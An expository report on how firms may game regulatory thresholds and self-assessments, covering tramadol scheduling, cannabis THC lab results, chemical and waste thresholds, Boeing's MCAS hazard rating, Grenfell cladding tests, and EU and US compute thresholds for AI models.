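Officials judge how strictly American law should control each medicine that people might abuse, and for a new drug much of the evidence comes from the company that wants to sell it. Most of these medicines have no number that a regulator could check by measuring again, as with an emissions reading. The drugs are also too few and too different to plot on a chart, so researchers can't test for bunching and must rely on individual cases. Cannabis is an exception, because laboratories measure its strength as a percentage and have produced a great many results.

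### How scheduling works

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts restricted drugs into five schedules by how likely people are to abuse them, whether they have an accepted medical use, and how much dependence they cause.

| Schedule | Opioid examples | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| I | heroin | none, because the drug has no accepted medical use |
| II | morphine, oxycodone, fentanyl | no refills, so each new supply needs a new prescription |
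| III | buprenorphine | up to five refills within six months |
| IV | pentazocine, and tramadol since 2014 | up to five refills within six months |
| V | some codeine products | lighter limits |

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) makes the final decision. It must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services, which relies on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for a scientific evaluation and a recommended schedule. If the health department advises against controlling a drug at all, the DEA cannot control it. Both weigh eight factors, which appear in this order in DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2013), the proposal to control the painkiller tramadol:

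- the drug's potential for abuse
- the scientific evidence on its effects
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- its history and current pattern of abuse
- how widespread, lasting and serious the abuse is
- the risk to public health
- how much dependence it causes
- whether it is an immediate ingredient of a drug already under control

There is no formula for converting the eight factors into a schedule. The legal tests are also comparative. The DEA can put a drug in Schedule IV only if it finds that the drug's potential for abuse is low compared with the drugs in Schedule III, so the outcome can depend on which drugs officials compare the drug with.

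A company that applies to sell a new drug acting on the brain must submit and summarise everything it has learned about abuse and dependence, and it also proposes a schedule. The FDA's specialist staff base their advice on this material, according to FDA's *Consulting the Controlled Substance Staff on Drug Abuse Potential and Labeling* (2022). The company's studies typically test whether animals trained to recognise a known drug respond the same way to the new one, whether animals will give themselves repeated doses, and whether people enjoy the effects. The FDA's staff can review the study plans in advance and ask for more studies, which limits the company's control. But the company runs the experiments and writes the summary, so when the FDA first considers a drug's potential for abuse, it relies largely on the company's own assessment.

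The dose a study uses can greatly affect its results. When researchers gave people a single dose of tramadol above the prescribed amount, its pleasurable effects were similar or close to those of morphine and oxycodone. A study limited to prescribed doses would probably have found much weaker effects.

A stricter schedule costs the seller money. Even in Schedule IV, businesses that handle a drug must register with the DEA, store it securely, count their stock every two years and keep records. For tramadol, the DEA estimated that this would cost $9.9 million a year across about 306,000 businesses, most of them medical practices, or about $32 each.

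Lost sales are probably the larger cost, and the DEA's estimate leaves them out. *A Comparison of the Abuse Liability of Tramadol, NSAIDs, and Hydrocodone* (Adams, Breiner and colleagues, 2006) cites earlier research finding that doctors are less likely to prescribe scheduled painkillers. *Competitive Effects of Federal and State Opioid Restrictions* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports that tramadol prescriptions reached 44 million in 2013. Even a 5 percent fall would have meant 2.2 million fewer prescriptions.

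### How tramadol stayed off the schedules

Tramadol is an opioid that the liver turns into a more active compound. The German company Grünenthal had sold it at home without controls since 1977. In 1995 Ortho-McNeil, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling it in the United States as Ultram, also without a schedule.

A committee of outside experts had advised the FDA to allow this. Earlier studies suggested that few people would abuse the drug, and the experts also worried that doctors would leave pain untreated if tramadol were a scheduled drug. Their condition was that an independent steering committee watch for abuse. Ortho-McNeil paid for that committee's work.

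Theodore Cicero of Washington University, who headed the steering committee, said in 1996 that the FDA and the company both saw the arrangement as an experiment, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Postmarketing Surveillance for Drug Abuse Supports Nonscheduled Status of Tramadol*. To look for abuse, the committee recruited 150 informants who ran methadone clinics or drug treatment programmes, read about 35 online discussion groups for drug users, and tracked sales by postcode.

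Thirteen of the first 75 cases it found were in Atlanta. Twelve of those 13 patients had a known history of opiate abuse, and their doctors had prescribed tramadol as a "nonaddictive" alternative. The steering committee met the company's local sales staff and reminded them to tell doctors that the drug had "low abuse, not no abuse potential". Reports from Atlanta then fell sharply.

The steering committee had to detect "unexpectedly high levels of abuse", a phrase that did not specify a rate. In practice, Cicero used the European rate as his benchmark, about 1.5 cases per 100,000 patients, which the FDA's advisers had already considered low. The American rate in 1996 was about the same, so he concluded that there was no reason to change the drug's status. Cicero, Adams and colleagues (1999), in *A postmarketing surveillance program to monitor Ultram (tramadol hydrochloride) abuse*, later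 reported that the rate had peaked at about 2 and then fallen below 1, which they took as support for leaving the drug unscheduled.

The rate was calculated as:

abuse rate = reported cases ÷ patients prescribed tramadol × 100,000

This fraction divides only the cases that somebody noticed and reported by the total number of patients. If one case in twenty reached the steering committee, a true rate of 20 would look like a rate of 1.

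*What is the addiction risk associated with tramadol?* (2005), a review in a family medicine journal, lists reasons to think that many cases went unreported. Doctors and patients reported cases voluntarily, and only 49 percent of the steering committee's surveys came back. The experts the committee surveyed worked with drug users who could often get stronger opioids and so had little reason to take tramadol.

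Emergency departments recorded far higher rates of problems with tramadol. For every 100,000 prescriptions, they handled 28 to 34 visits a year for non-medical use from 2004 to 2007, and about 46 in 2008. The figures are not directly comparable with the steering committee's, because they come from later years and include people who took too much of their own medicine. But many patients fill several prescriptions a year, so the rate per patient would be higher still.

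The steering committee also ran a trial of 11,352 people with chronic pain, which Adams and colleagues describe. Most received tramadol, hydrocodone or an ordinary anti-inflammatory drug at random. Interviewers then phoned them up to nine times over a year and scored them on signs of abuse, such as raising the dose without asking the doctor. Over the year, 2.7 percent of people on tramadol scored as abusers at least once, compared with 4.9 percent on hydrocodone and 2.5 percent on the anti-inflammatories. Since people hardly ever abuse anti-inflammatories, most of the tramadol cases were probably false alarms.

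This is good evidence that ordinary pain patients seldom abuse tramadol. But the trial excluded people with a current substance abuse problem, and Cicero and colleagues had found that 97 percent of reported cases involved people with a history of substance abuse. Patients could also switch drugs after the first prescription, and the researchers classified them by the drug they were taking at each interview, so the comparison was only partly random.

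Ortho-McNeil paid for work that relied on voluntary reports and on excluding drug abusers. Both would make abuse look rarer, though none of this shows that the company changed a result. In 1998 the FDA's advisers reviewed the steering committee's data along with federal reports of abuse, and the FDA left tramadol unscheduled.

### Why tramadol moved to Schedule IV

In late 2005 the DEA received four petitions to control tramadol, three of which asked for Schedule III. The DEA sent its data to the health department in April 2007, and the health department recommended Schedule IV in September 2010. The DEA published its proposal in November 2013, and the rule took effect on 18 August 2014. The two longest gaps, each more than three years, came while the agencies were preparing their own analyses, so the company's studies can't account for most of the delay after 2005.

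By 2013 the DEA could draw on records that the manufacturer did not control:

- Emergency visits for non-medical use rose from 4,849 in 2004 to 16,251 in 2010.
- Poison centres recorded 3,769 exposures in 2004 and 12,424 in 2011.
- Deaths involving tramadol in Florida rose from 106 in 2003 to 379 in 2011.
- The number of Americans who had ever used it non-medically rose from about 994,000 in 2002 to 2.6 million in 2011.

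Rising prescriptions explain part of these increases, but emergency visits per prescription rose too. The DEA also cited experiments in which monkeys gave themselves tramadol and rats trained on morphine responded to tramadol as if it were morphine.

The DEA chose Schedule IV for tramadol by comparing it with other opioids. In 2008 there were 45.8 emergency visits for non-medical use per 100,000 prescriptions of tramadol, compared with 62.7 for propoxyphene, a Schedule IV painkiller, and 40.2 for codeine. The rates were much higher for the drugs in Schedule II, and for hydrocodone and buprenorphine in Schedule III. The DEA's main comparison was with propoxyphene, although the FDA had recommended withdrawing that drug in 2010 because it could damage the heart.

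Tramadol's unscheduled status had also hidden some of the evidence of its abuse. Police laboratories identified the drug in 82 seized samples in 2000 and 1,806 in 2012. The DEA suspected that many laboratories didn't report tramadol because most states did not control it, and that it would have ranked much higher if they had. Official records therefore capture less of the abuse of an unscheduled drug, which helps it stay unscheduled.

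The manufacturer put up little public resistance at the end. Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson company that by then sold Ultram, said its supply chain was ready for the rescheduling, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Janssen's tramadol supply chain ready for DEA's rescheduling deadline* (2014). It had less to defend than in 1995, because Ultram was now one of 51 approved tramadol products. *DEA Controls Tramadol as a Schedule IV Controlled Substance* (Gilbert and Houck, 2014) reports that 16 of the 27 public comments supported the proposal and nine opposed it. Distributors wanted 120 days to install cages and alarms, but the DEA refused, according to FDAnews' *DEA Considers Tramadol a Schedule IV Controlled Substance*.

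Later evidence partly supports the manufacturer's original case. *A Systematic Review of Laboratory Evidence for the Abuse Potential of Tramadol* found that, in human studies, tramadol had a lower potential for abuse than the opioids it was compared with. The World Health Organization decided in 2018 that the drug needed monitoring but not international control.

But the same review notes that tramadol abuse is often reported in countries where other opioids are hard to get. In Egypt and some other African countries, up to 12 percent of young adults have reportedly abused it. The low American rate may therefore reflect the supply of stronger drugs as much as the properties of tramadol. Therapeutics Initiative's *Tramadol* (2021), a Canadian drug bulletin, partly attributes the crisis in Africa and the Middle East to the marketing of tramadol as a "safer opioid". In the United States, the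 consumer group Public Citizen asked for tramadol to be placed in Schedule II in its *Petition to the DEA and FDA on Tramadol* (2019).

### What the new schedule did to prescribing

Gupta and colleagues studied weekly insurance claims from 2007 to 2017. Tramadol prescriptions fell after the federal rule, and also in the twelve states that had put the drug in Schedule IV earlier. Most of the fall was in refills, which the schedule limits directly, but doctors also started fewer patients on the drug.

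Seven weeks after the tramadol rule, the DEA moved pills that combine hydrocodone with another painkiller from Schedule III to Schedule II. Hydrocodone prescriptions fell, but doctors prescribed more of other opioids, including tramadol, so the total number of opioid prescriptions did not measurably change in the short run. A company's sales can therefore depend on how its competitors' drugs are scheduled, as well as its own.

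### Ten years to move hydrocodone

Pure hydrocodone had been in Schedule II since the law took effect in 1971, but pills that combined it with another drug, such as the acetaminophen (paracetamol) in Vicodin, were in Schedule III. A company could therefore sell the same opioid under lighter rules by mixing it with an ordinary painkiller, and most hydrocodone on the market took this form. The mixture also has a medical purpose, so its popularity doesn't prove that companies chose it to avoid Schedule II.

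The DEA asked the health department to review the combinations in 2004 and 2009, and both times the department recommended keeping them in Schedule III. Wechsler, a journalist who covers drug regulation, reported in 2013 that the FDA had doubted a stricter schedule would help, because people were already abusing OxyContin and morphine, which were in Schedule II. Whether a stricter schedule would help is a reasonable policy question, but it is not one of the eight factors.

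The companies' opposition is easiest to see in 2013, when an FDA advisory panel considered moving the combination products to Schedule II. Nearly all of the 81 products were generics, and the generic drug makers' association warned that manufacturers and wholesalers would need larger vaults and new storage systems. Pharmacists and some doctors also objected. The panel still voted 19 to 10 for the move, which took effect in October 2014. The FDA's own doubts are enough to explain the earlier refusals.

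### Cannabis laboratories and the 20 percent line

THC is the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. In American states with legal cannabis markets, growers must send samples to a licensed laboratory, and the label shows the result. Growers choose the laboratory, much as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Many shops prefer cannabis flower with at least 20 percent THC, and some won't consider anything weaker. The 20 percent line has no biological or legal meaning, but it creates a commercial incentive that pushes results up.

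*The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) applied McCrary's density test to about 198,000 results from Nevada and Washington State. The last column converts the test's log difference into a percentage.

| Results tested | Number | Log difference at 20% THC | Extra results just above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, all laboratories | 55,523 | 0.43 | 54% |
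| Washington, all laboratories | 142,847 | 0.17 | 19% |
| Two Washington laboratories that were later suspended | 35,170 | 0.47 | 60% |
| Largest Washington laboratory | 39,981 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Suspended laboratories, shared growers only | 29,336 | 0.52 | 68% |
| Largest laboratory, shared growers only | 21,964 | 0.02 | 2% |

The last two rows cover only growers who used both the largest laboratory and at least one whose licence the state suspended for irregular testing. The jump appears only at the suspended laboratories. If growers had learned to produce plants just above 20 percent, it should appear wherever they sent their samples. Most likely, the suspended laboratories raised borderline results slightly, perhaps to keep their customers.

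Zoorob acknowledges that the test can't prove misconduct. Growers may have sent different plants to different laboratories, and the suspended laboratories are not typical, since regulators had already found problems at them. But they were two of the six largest in the state. Neither state required a particular method for measuring THC, so laboratories had some choice.

### Hemp growers want a low result

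Hemp producers have the opposite incentive. Hemp is cannabis with very little THC, and for years federal law set the limit at 0.3 percent delta-9 THC, the main form of the compound, by dry weight. A plant above the limit counts as marijuana, so a laboratory result determines whether a product falls under the Controlled Substances Act at all.

Some hemp producers ask laboratories for lower THC results, according to laboratory owners in Cannabis Business Times' *‘Lab Shopping’ For Deflated Potency, Reduced Contaminant Test Results Mar Hemp Industry*. Josh Wurzer, president of SC Labs, said his company refuses these requests but some others agree to them. Kelsey Hanley, a compliance consultant, described producers who send the same sample to several laboratories and accept only the results they want. States do not track hemp the way they track legal cannabis, so producers can easily hide the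 results they reject.

This testimony comes from people in the business, and laboratory owners have a reason to speak badly of competitors. It doesn't show how common the practice is. Retesting hemp products sold in shops would give a better answer. Researchers have retested medical cannabis edibles in California and Washington, and Zoorob notes that 60 percent contained much less than the label claimed.

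A producer could also pass without finding a lenient laboratory, because the limit counted only delta-9 THC. Raw cannabis contains mostly THCA, an acid that turns into THC when heated. Nevada and Washington therefore calculate the THC on their labels as:

total THC = 0.877 × THCA + THC

Flower with 20 percent THCA and 0.2 percent delta-9 THC has 17.7 percent total THC by this formula, but it meets a 0.3 percent limit that counts only delta-9. In November 2025 Congress passed a new definition of hemp, due to take effect a year later, that applies the 0.3 percent limit to total THC and caps finished products at 0.4 milligrams of THC per container. Even under the new definition, a producer who can choose the laboratory can look for a low result.

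## Can a hazard classification be argued down?

A hazard classification determines which safety duties apply to a site or a product. Some classifications depend on a quantity, such as kilograms of waste, and others on a judgement about how bad a failure would be. The manufacturer often makes that judgement itself, as drug companies do when they first assess a drug's potential for abuse. Investigators of two disasters found that manufacturers' assessments or test evidence had made products look safer than they were.

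### Waste counted by the month

American businesses that produce hazardous waste fall into three categories, depending on how much they produce in a calendar month. EPA's *Hazardous Waste Generator Regulatory Summary* sets out the duties of each:

| Duty | Up to 100 kg | Over 100 kg and under 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification number | no | yes | yes |
| Longest storage without a permit | no time limit | 180 days, or 270 if the waste travels over 200 miles | 90 days |
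| Staff training | none | basic | full |
| Emergency plan | none | basic | full |
| Report on shipments every two years | no | no | yes |

For acutely hazardous waste, the most dangerous kind, anything over 1 kg a month puts a business in the top category.

According to EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1986), the middle category has lighter duties because Congress wanted to protect health without overburdening small businesses. The agency kept the full standards for small businesses that run their own treatment or disposal facilities, because it thought those facilities were as dangerous as anyone else's.

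Counting waste monthly gives a business a reason to spread it out. Under the rules in force until 2016, a business that produced more than 1,000 kg in one month took on all the duties of the top category, even if it rarely produced so much. A workshop with 1,500 kg of old solvent to clear out could avoid those duties by clearing half in June and half in July. EPA (2016) called the old rule potentially burdensome and introduced an optional procedure for such one-off events.

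The count also measures weight, not toxicity. Suppose a factory produces 1,200 kg of toxic sludge a month, including 400 kg of water. If it changes its process so that the sludge contains only 100 kg of water, it produces 900 kg a month and drops a category, but the amount of poison is the same. *Economic Incentives to Encourage Hazardous Waste Minimization and Safe Disposal* (Belzer and Nichols, 1988) describes a dispute over whether this is an improvement. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said that waste reduction had to lower both mass and toxicity. The EPA accepted a lower volume alone, since concentrating waste can sometimes be useful.

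### Chemicals above a set stock

Other American rules apply to sites that hold more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical, usually measured as the amount on site at one time. According to the EPA's *Purchases but never receives or stores a hazardous chemical over threshold amount*, a business that buys more than 10,000 pounds of a chemical in a year does not have to report it if it never holds that much at once. Under the EPA's accident-prevention programme, the chemical in a delivery truck's tank does not count while the tank is attached to the truck's cab, because the EPA treats it as still in transport.

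The best data on how sites respond come from the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a security programme that began in 2007. It covered more than 300 chemicals, each with its own threshold quantity and concentration. A site that reached a threshold had to report within 60 days, however briefly it held the chemical. Officials then decided whether the site was high-risk and needed a security plan.

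By mid-2012, more than 1,800 sites had removed the listed chemicals completely, and more than 900 others had cut their stocks enough to stop being high-risk. A year later the combined total was more than 3,000, according to *Statement for the Record* (Wulf, 2013), testimony to Congress by the programme's director. The programme then covered 4,298 sites, and by November 2020 it covered 3,281. Sites typically left because they had removed the chemical, reduced it or switched to a weaker concentration, or because the owner had sold or closed the site, according to *CFATS Monthly Statistics* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had taken over the programme.

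These figures don't show how many sites changed because of the programme, since some would have closed or changed suppliers anyway. They also leave out sites that stayed below the threshold from the start, because those sites never had to report. By July 2013 officials had carried out only 358 of the inspections that precede approval of a security plan, so they had checked few sites in person.

Some sites above the threshold did not report at all. In April 2013 a fertilizer business in West, Texas, exploded, killing 15 people. It had stored far more ammonium nitrate than the threshold but had never reported to the security programme. Officials then had a national laboratory match their list of sites against the EPA's list for its accident-prevention programme. This can reveal a business that files with only one of the agencies, but not one that files with neither.

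Failure to report is not always deliberate. EPA, OSHA (the federal workplace safety agency) and CISA warn that some warehouses miss their duties because their stock systems don't alert them when they cross a threshold.

Congress let the security programme lapse on 28 July 2023. Since then the government has been unable to require sites to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology*. The lapse would have been a good test of whether the rule had kept stocks down, but the reports needed to detect a rise also stopped. Chemical industry associations have pushed to revive the programme, according to the trade publisher 3E.

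A reporting threshold can also make pollution seem to fall faster than it does. In Massachusetts, facilities report their toxic releases only if they make, process or use more than a set amount of a chemical. If a facility reduces its use from just above that amount to just below it, its reported releases fall to zero, even if it releases almost as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, estimates that this kind of non-reporting may account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in the state's toxic releases.

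### When a smaller stock only moves the hazard

A site that removes a chemical or replaces it with something safer achieves the rule's purpose. Reducing the stock usually helps too, because less can escape in one accident. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* advises small businesses to order smaller shipments so that they stay below the threshold. If a business can't reduce its stock, the guidelines suggest spreading it around the site, as long as a release in one place would not cause one in another. Staying below the threshold in this way is lawful, much as it is for American plants that stay below emissions thresholds by accepting a cap.

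Smaller shipments, however, mean more deliveries, which carry their own risk. Suppose a plant uses 60,000 pounds of ammonia a year and keeps a reserve of 2,000 pounds. If each delivery is 10,000 pounds, the plant needs six a year and its stock peaks at 12,000 pounds. If each is 5,000 pounds, it needs twelve a year and its stock peaks at 7,000 pounds, below the EPA's 10,000-pound threshold for ammonia. The worst leak from its tank is then smaller, but there are twice as many deliveries in which a hose could fail or a truck could crash. Whether people are safer depends on how much of the risk comes from storage and how much from delivery, which the threshold does not measure.

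Moving the stock to smaller sites has a similar drawback. OSHA's *Process Safety* cites an estimate that employers with 1 to 25 workers are 47 times more likely per employee to have a chemical release than facilities with 1,500 or more. Because that rate is per employee, a site with 25 workers would be only about 0.8 times as likely to have a release as a site with 1,500 (47 × 25 ÷ 1,500). But if a company split one large site's stock among five such sites, it could expect about four times as many releases, though each would probably be smaller.

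Small sites also have fewer duties. EPA (2020) estimated that about 80 percent of New England's ammonia refrigeration sites held less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. The accident-prevention programme does not cover these sites, but they must still identify their hazards, design and run the site safely, and limit the harm from any release. Of 50 companies the agency questioned, 34 identified their hazards only after it began its outreach. Most ice rinks and cold stores may not need 10,000 pounds of ammonia, so the 80 percent figure is not evidence of bunching.

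A site that falls below the threshold for its only covered process must formally leave the programme within six months. The form it files could help show why sites leave. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a February proposal to loosen the programme's rules, would change the information that form collects.

### How Boeing rated a failure of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, false readings from the sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

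Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its likely effect, and the rating determines how unlikely the failure must be. Under the guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the three most serious ratings are:

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | much higher workload for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
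| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that relies on that sensor alone is reliable enough if its failure is rated major, but 10,000 times too unreliable if its failure is rated catastrophic. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. A system that acts only when two independent sensors agree would fail about once in 10 billion hours, which is rare enough for a catastrophic rating. Rating the failure as catastrophic would therefore have forced Boeing to redesign MCAS, which relied on one sensor.

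The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would notice the unwanted movement within a few seconds, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, switch off the electric motor that moves the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In both accidents the faulty sensor also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to diagnose at once. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it, and on the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times.

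Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The first design could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time and worked only at high speed. The final design could move it by 2.5 degrees and worked at low speed too, but Boeing kept the same rating. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing.

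A US House committee, which published the most critical account in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting show that employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Training mattered commercially because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

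Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS and found that it met all the requirements. It also said that the assumptions about pilots were standard in the industry. Its chief executive told Congress in 2019 that the company had made mistakes. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can pull it up.

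The evidence of deliberate deception concerns training more than the hazard rating. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA training officials about when MCAS could operate. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. The documents on the rating itself show that Boeing relied on a favourable assumption and did not pass on a result that contradicted it, but not that the engineers who chose the rating believed it was wrong. A 2020 law now bars the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.

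### Fire tests on the Grenfell Tower cladding

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent renovation had covered the building with insulation that was mostly plastic foam, and with aluminium panels over it. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. English building guidance set stricter standards for outside walls more than 18 metres above the ground. Insulation on buildings that tall had to be of limited combustibility unless the complete wall passed a large fire test. The outer surface had to reach a certain class in smaller tests.

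The manufacturers arranged and paid for many of these tests. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold the products.

| Manufacturer and product | Result the company relied on | What it did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic, Reynobond 55 PE panels | class B for panels fixed with rivets | far worse results for panels folded into "cassettes", the form used at Grenfell |
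| Celotex, RS5000 insulation | a pass in the large test in May 2014 | a failure in February 2014, and extra fire-resistant boards in the wall that passed |
| Kingspan, K15 insulation | a pass in the large test in 2005 | that it had since changed the product, and that later tests with the new version had failed |

Arconic's French subsidiary tested both forms of its panel in 2004. It gave the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, the class B result but not the result for the cassette form. The board's 2008 certificate did not distinguish between the two forms, so a designer could reasonably assume that it covered both. Later tests put the cassette form in class E, near the bottom of the scale, and Arconic did not report these to the board either. The Inquiry concluded that the company had deliberately concealed the danger.

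Arconic rejected this, saying that its subsidiary had not misled or concealed information from certification bodies, customers or the public, and that the panels were safe to use as a building material and legal to sell in Britain.

Celotex's second test wall contained boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, close to the instruments whose readings determined whether it passed. Neither the laboratory's report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned the boards. The Inquiry called this a dishonest scheme to mislead customers and criticised the laboratory for its part. Even an honest pass would not have applied to Grenfell Tower, because the test wall had fibre-cement outer panels and the tower's were filled with polyethylene.

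Celotex replied that it had published the problems with its testing and marketing once they came to light after the fire, and that the building professionals were responsible for choosing the materials at Grenfell. It also said later independent tests showed that the wall system described in its marketing met the safety criteria. If so, the system might have passed without the boards, but buyers in 2014 could not have known that.

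Kingspan kept relying on its 2005 test until 2020. The Inquiry found that it had knowingly created a false market for K15 on tall buildings. Kingspan acknowledged what it called unacceptable historical failings in part of its British business, but pointed out that the Inquiry had not found that they caused the tragedy. K15 made up only a small part of the insulation on the tower.

These companies had less need to dispute a classification than Boeing did, because they could choose which tests to show.

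### Why disasters can't show how common this is

Investigators looked closely at MCAS and the Grenfell products because people had died. They could demand internal emails and test records that outsiders rarely see, so the two cases show how a safety assessment can go wrong. But because the cases were examined only after disasters, we can't infer from them how often assessments go wrong. We would expect two disasters from two bad assessments that were each certain to end in disaster, or from 2,000 that each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so.

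Hindsight also makes an engineer's worried email about a design look like an ignored warning after a crash. Many projects that ended well probably produced similar emails, but nobody has gone through them. To estimate how often classifications are argued down, researchers would need to examine assessments chosen without regard to how the projects turned out.

### Chemicals that companies classify themselves

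European chemical law comes closer to providing such a sample. Companies in the European Union classify the hazards of most substances themselves and must notify the European Chemicals Agency of the result. The agency publishes an inventory showing how many companies chose each classification. By the first deadline, in January 2011, companies had sent in about 3.1 million notifications for some 107,000 substances, an average of 29 per substance. Companies that disagree about a substance must make every effort to agree on an entry, but the agency does not settle the disagreement for them.

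A lower classification can free a site from regulatory duties without any reduction in its stock. EU rules on major accidents impose duties on a site that holds 5 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category, but the threshold for the next category is 50 tonnes. Moving a substance down one category therefore lets a site hold ten times as much before the duties begin.

Companies can also honestly disagree about a classification. A substance belongs in category 3 for poisoning by mouth if the dose that kills half the test animals is between 50 and 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and in category 4 if it is between 300 and 2,000. If two sound studies of the same substance give 280 and 320, they put it in different categories. Karmaus and colleagues (2022) compared repeated rat studies of the same chemicals and found that two studies led to the same hazard category only about 60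 percent of the time.

Counting disagreements in the inventory would therefore overstate how often companies choose a convenient result. Disagreement between companies that share the same studies would be more suspicious because test noise can't explain it, although their products may contain different impurities. A 2024 revision of the law requires companies to give a reason when they depart from the most severe classification in the inventory, which should make it easier to tell convenient choices from legitimate differences.

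Researchers could also compare companies' classifications with the binding ones that EU authorities set for some substances. But authorities tend to take up substances that already worry them, so this comparison has the same weakness as disaster inquiries. Reclassifying a random sample of substances would avoid this problem, much as the Gujarat researchers rechecked a random fifth of audit visits.

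## Can AI developers stay under a training-compute threshold?

Two engineers who count the operations in the same training run should get nearly the same number, whereas sound studies can put the same chemical in different hazard categories. A developer far above a compute threshold would therefore struggle to report a figure below it. A developer near the threshold could do so more easily, because it can lawfully use less compute and because it may be unclear whether some operations count.

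### The thresholds at the end of 2026

| Place | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California, since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | publish a safety report with each new model and report serious incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework |
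| New York, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

The United States also had a national threshold of 10^26, set by a 2023 executive order. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, reports that President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

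The EU's duty to notify can begin before a model exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, since they reserve their chips well ahead. A provider (a company that puts a model on the market) has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass 10^25. It must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it reached it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep track of the compute it actually uses, including any later training it does on the same model. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

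A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for instance with benchmark results. Promising safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission reasons that a model needing them still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the law as of July 2026. The power to designate these models reduces the benefit of stopping just short of the threshold. A French firm that declared 49 employees could expect to avoid the rules for larger firms, but a developer that stops at 9 ×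 10^24 operations can't be sure of avoiding designation.

How much this power deters developers depends on whether the Commission uses it. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, based on an internal document, that in February 2026 the Commission gave low priority to the rules setting out the criteria for designation. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the notice with which it opened enforcement in August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), mentions no designated model.

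Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

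### Counting the operations

The most direct way to count training compute is to multiply four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 of them for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation:

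16,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

To report less than 10^25 operations, the developer would have to leave out more than three-quarters of the training compute. It could claim to have used 3,600 chips instead of 16,000, trained for 20 days instead of 90, or reached a utilisation of 8 percent, but any of these claims would look strange to an engineer.

The other common method starts from the model. For a standard large language model:

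training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct it.

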